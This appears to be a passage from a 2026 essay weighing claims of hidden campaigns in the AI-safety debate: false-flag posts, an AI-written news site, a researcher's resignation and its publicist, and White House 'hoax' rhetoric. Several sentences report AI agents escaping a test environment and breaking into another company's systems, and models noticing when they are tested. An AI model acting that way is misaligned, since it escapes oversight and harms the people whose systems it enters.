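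The post with the rifle appeared two weeks before somebody attacked Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that industry insiders, including OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". If people working for the super PAC's affiliate wrote John Doomer's posts, they were producing the kind of rhetoric their allies blamed on the other side. In Jowett and O'Donnell's terms, the posts would then be black propaganda, because the writers lied about who they were.

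The public evidence for that is circumstantial. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* says that the accounts' posts were spread almost exclusively by people tied to the super PAC, and names Vlasto and OpenAI's Jason Kwon. It would be odd for one political network to be nearly the whole audience of obscure accounts it had nothing to do with. But people like to share posts that mock their opponents, or in which an opponent seems mad, and Kwon could have reposted something without knowing who wrote it. A contractor's invoice or the accounts' registration details would be much better evidence.

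The Tech Oversight Project states as fact that Leading the Future paid for "false-flag calls for violence". Both parts of this claim go beyond the evidence: nobody has published proof of payment, and some of the posts, such as the one about dryer lint, look more like parody than incitement. Parody is a poor excuse for the rifle post, though, because someone who saw only that post could easily have taken it for a real threat from an activist.

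OpenAI said the same month that it does not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations". This denial covers only OpenAI's own role and leaves open what the super PAC or Build American AI might have done.

Critics often quote extreme posts as evidence that doomers are dangerous. After this episode, a post from an anonymous account is weaker evidence unless someone can establish who runs the account. Some extreme rhetoric does come from safety advocates, such as John Sherman, a former broadcast journalist who suggested on his own podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks.

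### The Acutus news site

The Wire by Acutus, a news site launched in December 2025, published an article about Sherman's remark. The article named the clients of Sherman's video production firm and said Acutus had asked each of them whether they planned to keep working with him. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says the campaign group received an email in February from one of the site's reporters, "Michael Chen", about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". In April Chen wrote to Nathan Calvin of Encode, who became suspicious and sent the email to Johnston.

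Chen almost certainly does not exist. For *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston ran the site's 94 articles through a program that detects machine-written text. It classified 69% as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, so the code the site sent to every visitor's browser is better evidence. It included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions for an "AI interviewer" to ask. The site's public records also showed that Acutus, which described its articles as "expert-sourced journalism", had published 42 that its automated reviewer still marked as needing revision. In a typical case, someone worked through the reviewer's corrections in 44 seconds.

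Joseph Fuller, a Harvard professor, answered questions from the site that probably came from software. He wrote that he was pleased to help "a number of independent journalists".

Johnston had a harder time showing who was responsible. Only four posts on X had ever linked to the site. Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Acutus quoted Hynes as an expert, and its articles often suited Novus's clients. One of those clients was Targeted Victory, the consultancy whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future.

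Much like Wang's argument about *Pacing the Frontier*, this one links people through a chain of acquaintances and clients, without a document in which anybody gives an order. Johnston was also an interested party, since OpenAI had subpoenaed his organisation and he believed that the same political network was attacking him through an anonymous account. He presented the last step of his argument as a guess ("If I'm right"), and Futurism agreed that the link to OpenAI was "not a smoking gun".

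Leading the Future then confirmed part of the chain. In a post that Obsolete reproduces, it said that it had not known about or used the site, but that a third-party vendor appeared to have used it "without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. Wang's argument has never been confirmed in this way. The admission makes it likely that someone the super PAC was paying used a fake news site, but it doesn't show that anyone at Leading the Future asked for the articles or knew how the vendor worked. No one has proved that Novus owns Acutus, either.

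The evidence connecting Acutus to OpenAI is weaker still. Only about 14 of the site's articles, or 15%, were about AI. Others favoured the pharmaceutical industry, cryptocurrency firms and Republican Senate candidates, so the site looks more like a service for many clients than a project of one AI company. PauseAI's article treats OpenAI as the likely backer, which the evidence doesn't justify.

The site failed as propaganda. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* says that it attracted almost no readers and has published nothing since Johnston's report. Even an organised, deceptive and well-connected campaign can have no measurable effect on the public, so the lists of grants from which critics of AI safety infer influence do not by themselves show it.

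### How close OpenAI is to the super PAC

Many critics call Leading the Future OpenAI's super PAC. Brockman gave it at least $25 million and told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. Lehane took part in early conversations that led to it. He says he is "not involved" in the group's daily decisions and that OpenAI doesn't directly fund any super PAC. The company says the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity and that no outside political group speaks for it.

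The strongest evidence against OpenAI's account is a text message that Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, sent in June to Veronica Irwin, a reporter at *Transformer*. According to Obsolete, he referred to OpenAI as a funder. OpenAI denied it. Leamer should know who funds his organisation, but he may have been using the company's name loosely to mean Brockman. A payment record would settle the matter, but a dark-money group doesn't have to publish one.

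In Washington, the distinction between a company and a donor tied to it may not matter much. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy there, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. The *New York Times* reporter Teddy Schleifer pointed out that a company can disown a personal donation or take credit for it, as convenient. Dustin Moskovitz's personal stake in Anthropic raises a similar problem. In both cases the money gives outsiders a reason to ask whether the company and the donor act together, but it doesn't prove that they do.

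### The charge when Build American AI makes it

Leamer has made the charge of paid propaganda himself. In a *New York Post* column quoted on bubbles.town, he complained of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism with zero regard for the consequences". He may well be a hypocrite, since he heads Build American AI, which was caught paying for unlabelled videos. But FLI's adverts and the videos sponsored by safety groups exist whatever his group has done, and whether safety groups deceive people depends on their own conduct.

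However, Build American AI's record is a good reason to check his figures. The same column cites a report in which the Bull Moose Project says that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. Those totals can hardly be for AI alone, since AI accounted for only about a third of Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2025. The report's figure of more than $611 million in political giving combines donations to candidates with money for dark-money groups and other organisations, so it is not comparable with the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional races.

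Proof of the charge against AI safety advocates would look something like Lorenz's evidence about the industry's campaigns, which included a price, a named agency and a named client. Critics of AI safety have yet to produce all three for a hidden campaign by a safety group, although OpenAI's subpoenas gave it a better chance than most of finding them. This may be partly because the Midas Project investigates the AI industry, while no equally persistent group examines safety groups' influencers.

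Such an investigator would probably find something. *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* (Bensinger and Thompson, September 2026) describes campaigns that pay ordinary people small fees to post political videos. One campaign had paid them to call for tighter regulation of AI.

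## The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Sixteen days later Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, reported that a public relations firm called DEY. had been booking his interviews, although he had denied working with outside organisations. Critics of AI safety advocacy cite this case more often than any other as proof that someone is staging the fear of AI.

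### What Coxon said

According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X on a Tuesday evening, California time. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were racing towards an AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his prediction that such systems would soon be able to "hack anything". His best-known line was that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", possibly before the decade ended. He also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

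Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon acknowledged none of this was secret. He told Axios the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China was already helping people justify pressing ahead. He also said models now often know when someone is testing them. Axios called him a whistleblower, but "dissenter" might be a better word, because he doesn't seem to have leaked any documents and his main factual claim was about what his colleagues believed.

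Coxon told Time that the leading companies should at least agree not to speed up the use of their own models to build better ones. *Pacing the Frontier* had asked the government for something similar in July. In the thread, he wrote that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", as Gizmodo reported. Forlini (2026) still complained in Fortune that he had failed to tell the public what to do about the danger.

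### Agreement inside Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied within hours that Coxon was correct and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Stanciuc (2026) reported the reply in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, also said in a thread that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction.

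By 13 September the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had joined them. paddo quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and objects that he went on to publish a plan to keep building. (Amodei's essay of 12 September had also urged the industry to cooperate on slowing down.)

These replies support most of what Coxon said about his colleagues' beliefs, but not his deadline. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the next ten years, by 2036, at more than 10%, while Coxon had written about the end of the current decade. Three people can't speak for everyone who builds AI, and the median researcher in the surveys described earlier gave 5% with no deadline. Hubinger is also not an entirely independent witness, because before he joined Anthropic he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its very pessimistic view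 of AI.

Some critics were angrier about the replies than about the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport called the replies the more shocking part of the story. He takes Anthropic's staff at their word, so his complaint is hard to reconcile with the charge that they are pretending to be afraid.

### The scholarship and the fellowship

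The most detailed argument about Coxon's past is in Goertzel's essay of 15 September. Goertzel had more or less believed the story that Coxon was a programmer frightened by his own work, until his son began to look into it. Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from two EA funds, in 2021, two years before he joined OpenAI. In 2022 he was said to have received $20,159 from a scholarship programme run by Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Goertzel concluded that Coxon had feared AI for years and had taken jobs at the labs to change them from within. The EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours had long advised people to do this.

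Goertzel credits the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, with finding the scholarship figure in the foundation's filings. He is sure that the programme existed but calls the exact sum "online gossip", because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. American private foundations have to list their grants in public tax returns, so the return for the right year should show whether the figure is right.

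If the figure is correct, Coxon once took money from the largest donors associated with EA. This is weak support for the money claim, because the sum is about a fifth of what most Horizon fellows earned in a year and it came four years before he resigned. The connection through Newspeak House is weaker still, since a college can take a donor's grant without passing any of it to a particular fellow. A payment in 2026 to Coxon or to a firm helping him would be far better evidence, but Goertzel doesn't report one.

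Goertzel's stronger argument is that people can learn less about the labs from Coxon's resignation if he was already frightened when he arrived. People take an insider's warning seriously partly because they assume that he saw something frightening inside. A vegetarian who quits a job at a slaughterhouse similarly reveals less about the place than a butcher who quits. Goertzel is right that Coxon's history belonged in the story, and that many readers would have judged the warning differently if they had known it.

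But this history doesn't show a plan. Coxon's scholarship for people interested in the long-term future suggests that he may have thought about AI risk in 2022, but it doesn't show what he believed. Pretraining also makes models more capable, and his projects at OpenAI included GPT-4o, a major commercial model. That would be strange work for someone a movement had sent to slow the company down. An old belief also doesn't explain why he left in September 2026. He told Axios that models had become harder to monitor while the pressure to win had grown.

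His past also has little bearing on his claim about what his colleagues believe, because they confirmed most of it. Goertzel has a stake in the dispute too, since he has spent decades trying to build human-level AI and leads a project with that aim.

### The media tour and the publicist

Coxon had arranged some of the publicity in advance, giving the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, according to Gizmodo. The next day Time published Booth's interview with him, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), and TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) covered another with the television presenter Anderson Cooper. By Thursday, 10 September, he had also spoken to WIRED (Gonzales, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, 2026). NPR broadcast an interview with him that evening and published it online as *Former Anthropic researcher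 outlines threat of AI going rogue* (Pierre, Detrow and Jarenwattananon, 2026).

The resignation drew suspicion almost as quickly. On Thursday afternoon, Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, on the conservative site Townhall, that the story had become "a lot more complicated".

The speed of the tour is poor evidence of a plan, because any editor who saw how far the thread had spread would have wanted an interview. The exclusive is better evidence, since Coxon must have dealt with the newspaper before he resigned in public, but he could have approached it without help.

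Pirate Wires' report would show more than that. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, copied the publication's announcement from X to Free Republic, a conservative forum. It makes two claims that rest on different evidence:

- DEY., which represents "many of the most prominent AI safetyists", was booking Coxon's interviews. Pirate Wires attributes this to "familiar sources".
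- DEY. had also booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, so that they overlapped with Coxon going public. This comes from one source "who had direct knowledge". Soares is the president of MIRI and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

The announcement names none of these sources and includes no reply from Coxon, Soares or DEY. News organisations often rely on unnamed sources, as Semafor did when it asked newsrooms about their Tarbell fellows, but readers then have to trust the outlet. The founder of Pirate Wires, Mike Solana, has also been chief marketing officer of Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. This tie to the AI industry is a good reason to ask for documents, but not to reject the report.

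Other outlets made the evidence sound better than it was. The day after the report, Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, presented it on RedState. "Receipts" is slang for proof, usually documents or screenshots, whereas the announcement relied on what people had told a reporter. (RedState and Townhall both belong to Townhall Media, but a shared owner is no more proof of coordination than a shared donor.)

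If the first claim is true, its importance depends on when DEY. started working for Coxon. He had suddenly become famous and might well have hired a publicist on Wednesday morning to handle the requests, in which case the firm would have had no part in his resignation. The second claim is more serious. If DEY. booked Soares because it knew what Coxon was about to do, a firm that works for several safety advocates was planning around the resignation before it happened, and that would be real coordination.

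Some overlap could also happen by chance, because a firm with many clients in AI safety probably has one of them booked most weeks. The firm's emails to producers would show when it arranged the interviews and what it said about the timing.

Neither claim shows that anyone persuaded Coxon to resign or told him what to say. By contrast, in the offer Sabine Hossenfelder described, the lobbying firm had already written her script. Coxon's tone varied a good deal. He told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly" and, according to TMZ, told Cooper that people didn't have to worry about AI wiping out the world yet. But in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, he compared AI development to *Terminator*. An agency in charge of his message would presumably have chosen one tone, and would probably have given the public a petition to sign or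 a bill to support, which Forlini found missing.

### How other whistleblowers have used advisers

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, had more help than anyone has alleged Coxon had. In 2021 she gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, which published a series of articles before she revealed her name on television. Bryson Gillette, a public relations firm run by a former spokesman for Barack Obama, handled her publicity in the United States. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar, helped with press and government relations in Europe. Her lawyers came from Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that had received money from Omidyar.

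Haugen's critics could therefore point to a billionaire, a publicist and an exclusive. These had no bearing on whether Facebook's own researchers had found that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies, which reporters could check by reading the research.

AI researchers have also sought advice. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of AI companies, including Daniel Kokotajlo, published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had advised Haugen, represented the group without charge.

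People who sincerely fear something have good reasons to get help with the press. They may never have spoken to a journalist, and a former employee who says too much can break a confidentiality agreement. A publicist also helps them reach more people. Press help is therefore about equally easy to explain whether the speaker is sincere or the event was staged, so learning about it should change few minds.

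Coxon offered his own account, so an observer has to decide how far to trust him. Haugen had documents, and the public didn't have to rely on her character.

### What he said about outside help

A false denial would affect that trust. According to Pirate Wires, Coxon "insisted that he wasn't working with any third party organizations". This is the publication's paraphrase, and its announcement doesn't quote Coxon, name the interviewer or give the date. RedState's headline changed this to "No Outside Help", a much broader denial.

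Whether he lied depends on the missing details. If an interviewer asked whether an advocacy group was behind the resignation, Coxon could have said no without thinking of a publicist. A denial on Tuesday night would also have been true if he did not hire DEY. until Wednesday. But if DEY. arranged an interview and he said in it that nobody was helping him, he deceived the audience on a matter it had good reason to ask about.

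A lie of that kind would support the concealment claim and hurt Coxon's credibility more than hiring a publicist would. He could have said, "A PR firm is helping me with interviews," and most viewers would not have minded. Someone who hides a small fact to make a warning sound more spontaneous might also distort larger ones. Listeners would then have to be more careful with statements that rest on his word alone, such as his reasons for leaving. His claim that people at Anthropic fear extinction would still have support, because Hubinger and Marks made it under their own names.

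So far, the accusation rests on sources whom nobody outside Pirate Wires can question, but journalists could help settle whether it is true. If DEY. booked the interviews, producers at several news organisations dealt with the firm and know when it first contacted them. They could also have told their audiences about the firm's role at the time.

Pirate Wires argued that it was in the public's interest to know "who, exactly, is behind it". That is a fair demand, but its announcement doesn't say who paid DEY. Coxon may have paid the firm himself, the firm may have worked for free, or an AI safety donor may have paid. Only a donor's payment would connect the publicity to the wider movement's funding.

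### What he gave up and what he kept

The best evidence that Coxon was sincere is financial. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and he told Axios that he left after four. Someone motivated by money would have done better to wait two more months and collect the first shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. The reports don't include the value of the shares, and Anthropic was still a private company when he left.

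The two-month figure depends on Coxon's own account of when he started. Goertzel notes that reports of his time at Anthropic ranged from six weeks to four months. If it was only six weeks, his first shares would have been more than four months away, and leaving would have been a somewhat smaller sacrifice.

Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. Under the theory that warnings are advertising for AI, he could profit from his own warning. But he had accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and if that led to a ban on improving models, his shares would probably lose value. The shares are worth mentioning whenever he is described as having nothing to gain, but they give him mixed incentives at most.

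He also gained a reputation. He told Time that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo started, which published *AI 2027*. He also mentioned independent commentary, or a job at an organisation that audits AI companies, to WIRED. Fame would help with any of these, and safety donors fund much of this work. So he had something to gain as well as lose, though few people would give up shares in Anthropic for the chance of a job at a nonprofit.

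The money he gave up and his colleagues' agreement together make it very likely that he meant what he said. The scholarship is also evidence that he was sincere, because it suggests he was interested in the long-term future years before he had an audience.

One of the better replies to Coxon starts from the fact that sincere people can still be wrong. Willison (2026) summarises the essay, "The contagion of fear", in which the engineer Bryan Cantrill recalls how his own youthful mistakes once caused unjustified panic among less technical people. On his account, frightened experts could frighten everyone else by being confident and mistaken, without any secret campaign.

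### 169 million views

The thread had more than 115 million views on Wednesday, according to Axios, and more than 150 million by Thursday afternoon, when Forlini was writing. By Sunday the total was 169 million, which paddo calculates was 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. (X counts a view each time someone sees a post, so the number of people was smaller.)

These figures limit how much DEY. could have contributed. At least 68% of the views had come by some point on Wednesday, when the interviews had barely begun, so the interviews on Wednesday evening and Thursday can't have caused most of the thread's spread. The *Wall Street Journal*'s exclusive may have helped the thread at the start, and television presumably carried the warning to people who never use X. Paid or automated accounts could also have promoted the thread, and researchers could look for them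 with Schoch and colleagues' method, but neither Goertzel's essay nor Pirate Wires' announcement contains evidence of that kind.

Coxon's message was not new. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) described it as echoing concerns from inside and outside the industry. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), Lichtenberg asked why it had succeeded where so many similar warnings had failed. Coxon told WIRED it was "a question of timing". OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment less than two months earlier, so readers had a recent example of the loss of control he was describing.

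Hubinger's reply probably added to the coverage. A resignation letter is one person's opinion, and companies usually answer with a bland statement, but Hubinger, a senior employee, publicly agreed that same night that the company's product might kill everybody. Reporters could then write a second story about Anthropic's reaction and a third about Amodei's partial agreement.

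## The White House and the backlash of September 2026

On 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon's thread, President Trump wrote on his social network, Truth Social, "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," adding that only China was happy about it. In other posts that day he called "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he was responding to Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had called for more government oversight of AI.

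Some of Trump's allies had said similar things the week before. David Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). In *What's Behind the Current Anti-AI Propaganda Campaign?*, on the conservative site HotAir, Strom (2026) wondered why Coxon had attracted so much more attention than Altman had for saying much the same. Unlike Trump, Strom allowed that the danger might be real, writing that neither he nor anybody else knew whether AI threatened humanity and that the warnings deserved some worry.

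### The evidence for a hoax

A hoax requires someone who knows the story is false, so Trump was accusing people of insincerity as well as coordination. The posts that ABC News and Basu quote contain a comparison and a question, but they don't name a plan, a payment or a document.

Trump compared the fear of AI to the Russia investigation, his impeachments and climate change, all of which he calls hoaxes. Basu notes that Trump has also called the Epstein files and complaints about the cost of living hoaxes. He applies the word so widely that it conveys little about any one subject, and climate change is a poor example of a hoax because scientists have measured it.

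Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant to make the chief executives look suspicious, but his question conflicts with Sacks's older theory that Anthropic wanted rules because they would hurt its smaller rivals. If the rules would ruin Anthropic, asking for them goes against its commercial interest and is fairly good evidence that the company means what it says. If they would help it, an ordinary commercial motive explains the request.

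Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. The government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI needs no control, because banning a model is a form of control. A guardrail that depends on one president would also last only until he left office.

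The same day, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an on-stage interview at the *All-In* podcast's conference in Los Angeles. Over speakerphone, Trump told thousands of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang agreed that people were too alarmed. He may well be right, but Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, so anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his financial interests should discount Huang's reassurance too.

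### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

That week a Defense Department account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", according to Scribner. The department had a stake in the debate, because it was still in court with Anthropic over the "supply-chain risk" label.

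The administration's charge had some factual support beyond the movement's funding of AI safety work. *Time* found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, although neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. But the slogan wrongly implies that people who share a philosophy are under common direction. Scribner mentions that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. OpenAI's president later became one of the biggest donors to a super PAC that fights AI regulation, so the grant evidently didn't give Open Philanthropy lasting control over OpenAI's leaders.

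The administration's main argument against EA was that its view of AI would let China overtake the United States. That is a serious reason to oppose a slowdown, but it isn't evidence that anybody invented the danger. A government could believe both that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and that losing a race to China would be worse.

On 21 September the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that opposes online censorship, published a longer version of the argument in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), which compared AI safety experts to the specialists who once advised social media companies on disinformation. Its targets included METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The foundation objected that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders and that METR worked with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half of its funding from the federal government.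 Neither fact shows whether METR's tests are any good. The foundation had a better point about power, because a law that forced AI companies to admit outside evaluators would give those evaluators considerable influence, and the public would need to know who chose them.

### Divisions in the cabinet and a new name for AI

Trump's advisers did not all agree with him. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Atlantic*, describes the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as open to regulation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted the government to stay out of the way, and Vice President JD Vance questioned why AI companies were suddenly so keen on rules. Wiles and Bessent may not have feared extinction, since OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July and that alone could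 be a reason to want rules. Still, the whole cabinet did not necessarily share the president's view that the threat was a "hoax".

Trump did not soften his position in public. On 21 September he again dismissed the idea that robots would soon attack people (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026). The next day he told the United Nations that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", and promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026).

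On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order is headed "President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence". The website's menu still had a page called "Lead the World in AI". A week later, the Justice Department told its staff to use the new term, including in court filings "when appropriate". On 8 October, Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*, points out that the order binds only federal agencies. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026) that Trump was still saying on 29 November that the new term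 would be mandatory in the United States.

The new name is likely to cause confusion, because researchers already use "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly surpasses people in almost every area. AI safety advocates fear that kind of AI most, and FLI's petition would prohibit it. In early November Trump declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and offered to work with states that wanted more of it (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). He presumably meant AI in general. None of these later statements identified the people behind the supposed conspiracy.

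### Johnston's 10,000 tweets

Tyler Johnston, who had exposed the Acutus news site, suspected that the attacks on AI safety were themselves a campaign, and he published his analysis in Model Republic on 25 September. He had a political and a personal interest in the matter, because he headed the Midas Project, a group on the safety side of the debate that OpenAI had subpoenaed.

Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, then plotted how often each appeared from day to day. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

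All nine had circulated for a long time, but they rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. Johnston attributes much of the activity to a network of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives. He names Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, the *All-In* podcast, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Alliance for the Future, a dark-money group that opposes regulation. He concludes from this that the charge of running a messaging campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

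Johnston concedes several exceptions. Some of the busiest critics, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", have no known ties to the industry. A few are on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who thinks the fear is hype that helps the companies. The left-leaning site Talking Points Memo was also suspicious, in *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* Johnston also couldn't establish whether some commentators had links to the industry.

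None of the groups he named seems to have published a reply. They could easily answer that Leading the Future exists to oppose AI regulation and says so, and that nobody should be surprised when its staff argue against regulation under their own names.

### What a spike in tweets can show

Johnston selected accounts because they were pushing a message, so his sample can't show how common the message was or what share of the people spreading it had ties to the industry. Suppose 1,000 accounts criticised AI safety advocates that month and 50 of them belonged to people with industry ties. Those 50 people talk about AI for a living, so they post more and other users share their posts more. A search for prominent critics might well find 40 of them but only 20 of the other 950. Two thirds of the sample would then have industry ties, compared with 5% of all the critics.

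The timing does not prove there was a plan, because anyone who thought Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay were nonsense had a reason to say so that week anyway. Johnston himself writes that Amodei's essay probably prompted the attacks on METR, which suggests an innocent explanation for them.

He also describes the two sides differently. He called the rise in support for AI safety after the resignation a "preference cascade", meaning that people felt free to express an opinion they had been keeping to themselves, but he called the rise in opposition in the same weeks a "backlash campaign". He may be right about both, but the timing alone doesn't show that one was spontaneous and the other organized. Sacks and his co-hosts had accused the safety side of the same thing within days of Coxon's thread, when they suggested that the warnings were a "psyop".

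Johnston had better evidence in an earlier case. For *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), published in January, he found suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale. The posts attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. A shared trigger explains why people post on the same day, but not why they use the same words. Researchers could also apply Schoch and colleagues' stricter test, for identical posts made within a minute of each other, to the September tweets.

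A random sample of all tweets about AI safety from that month would show how much of the criticism came from the industry's side. Researchers could then check whether accounts with industry ties started each line of attack or copied it from others. They could also run the same searches for supporters of AI safety and count how many worked for groups funded by safety donors. If the two sides had similar shares of professionals, the September backlash would look like an ordinary political fight.

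The analysis does show that many of the people calling AI safety a paid campaign were themselves paid to oppose AI regulation or had invested in AI companies, and that government accounts joined in. The charge about money therefore holds for a number of the accusers, as it does for many of the accused. Coordination remains unproven. Any case that the accusers concealed their interests would rest mainly on the commentators whose links Johnston couldn't establish, because a venture capital firm that posts from its own account isn't hiding its involvement.

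### Foreign media and American data centres

Trump's remark about China echoed an accusation that the AI industry had been making since at least June. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that pro-AI groups blamed China and other countries for a barrage of what they believed were automated posts against data centres. The same month, Republicans on a House committee asked the FBI for a briefing.

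The most detailed evidence came in July from Alethea, a company that tracks online influence for corporate clients. Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) covers January to June and describes three kinds of activity:

- State media: Russian, Chinese and Iranian outlets mentioned data centres about 700 times, or roughly four times a day between them.
- Covert operations: a Russian group known as Storm-1516 published invented stories on fake copies of technology news sites.
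- Mass-produced content: Facebook groups with names such as "Life in Oklahoma", which people in Bangladesh were running, shared AI-generated pictures attacking data centres.

Some of this is plainly deceptive. But the Storm-1516 stories were about a data centre in Armenia, and one claimed it faced an earthquake within 35 days. The Facebook groups pretended to be local, which is a form of astroturfing, but Alethea doesn't show that any government was behind them. The people running them may only have wanted clicks. Four mentions a day is not many for the state media of three countries, especially as some of the coverage was for domestic audiences.

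Much of the rest was true. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) found that nearly every example was a foreign outlet translating or reposting American work. Pro-Russian accounts, for instance, shared thermal images that PBS had already broadcast. Alethea didn't dispute this, but replied that foreign actors often don't need to invent anything.

Alethea has a commercial reason to make the threat sound large. Its original article, *how state actors and ai slop are amplifying data center revolt*, warns of "stalled permits, radicalized opposition" and ends by offering companies its monitoring services. But when Richards asked about the effect of the foreign posts, the company acknowledged that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact."

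### Amplifying a concern and creating one

Alethea claims only that foreign states amplify a worry people already have, repeating it so that more people hear it or it seems more widespread. It writes that these states "did not create this grievance". Trump's word "conspiracy" suggests that people were given a worry they would not otherwise have had.

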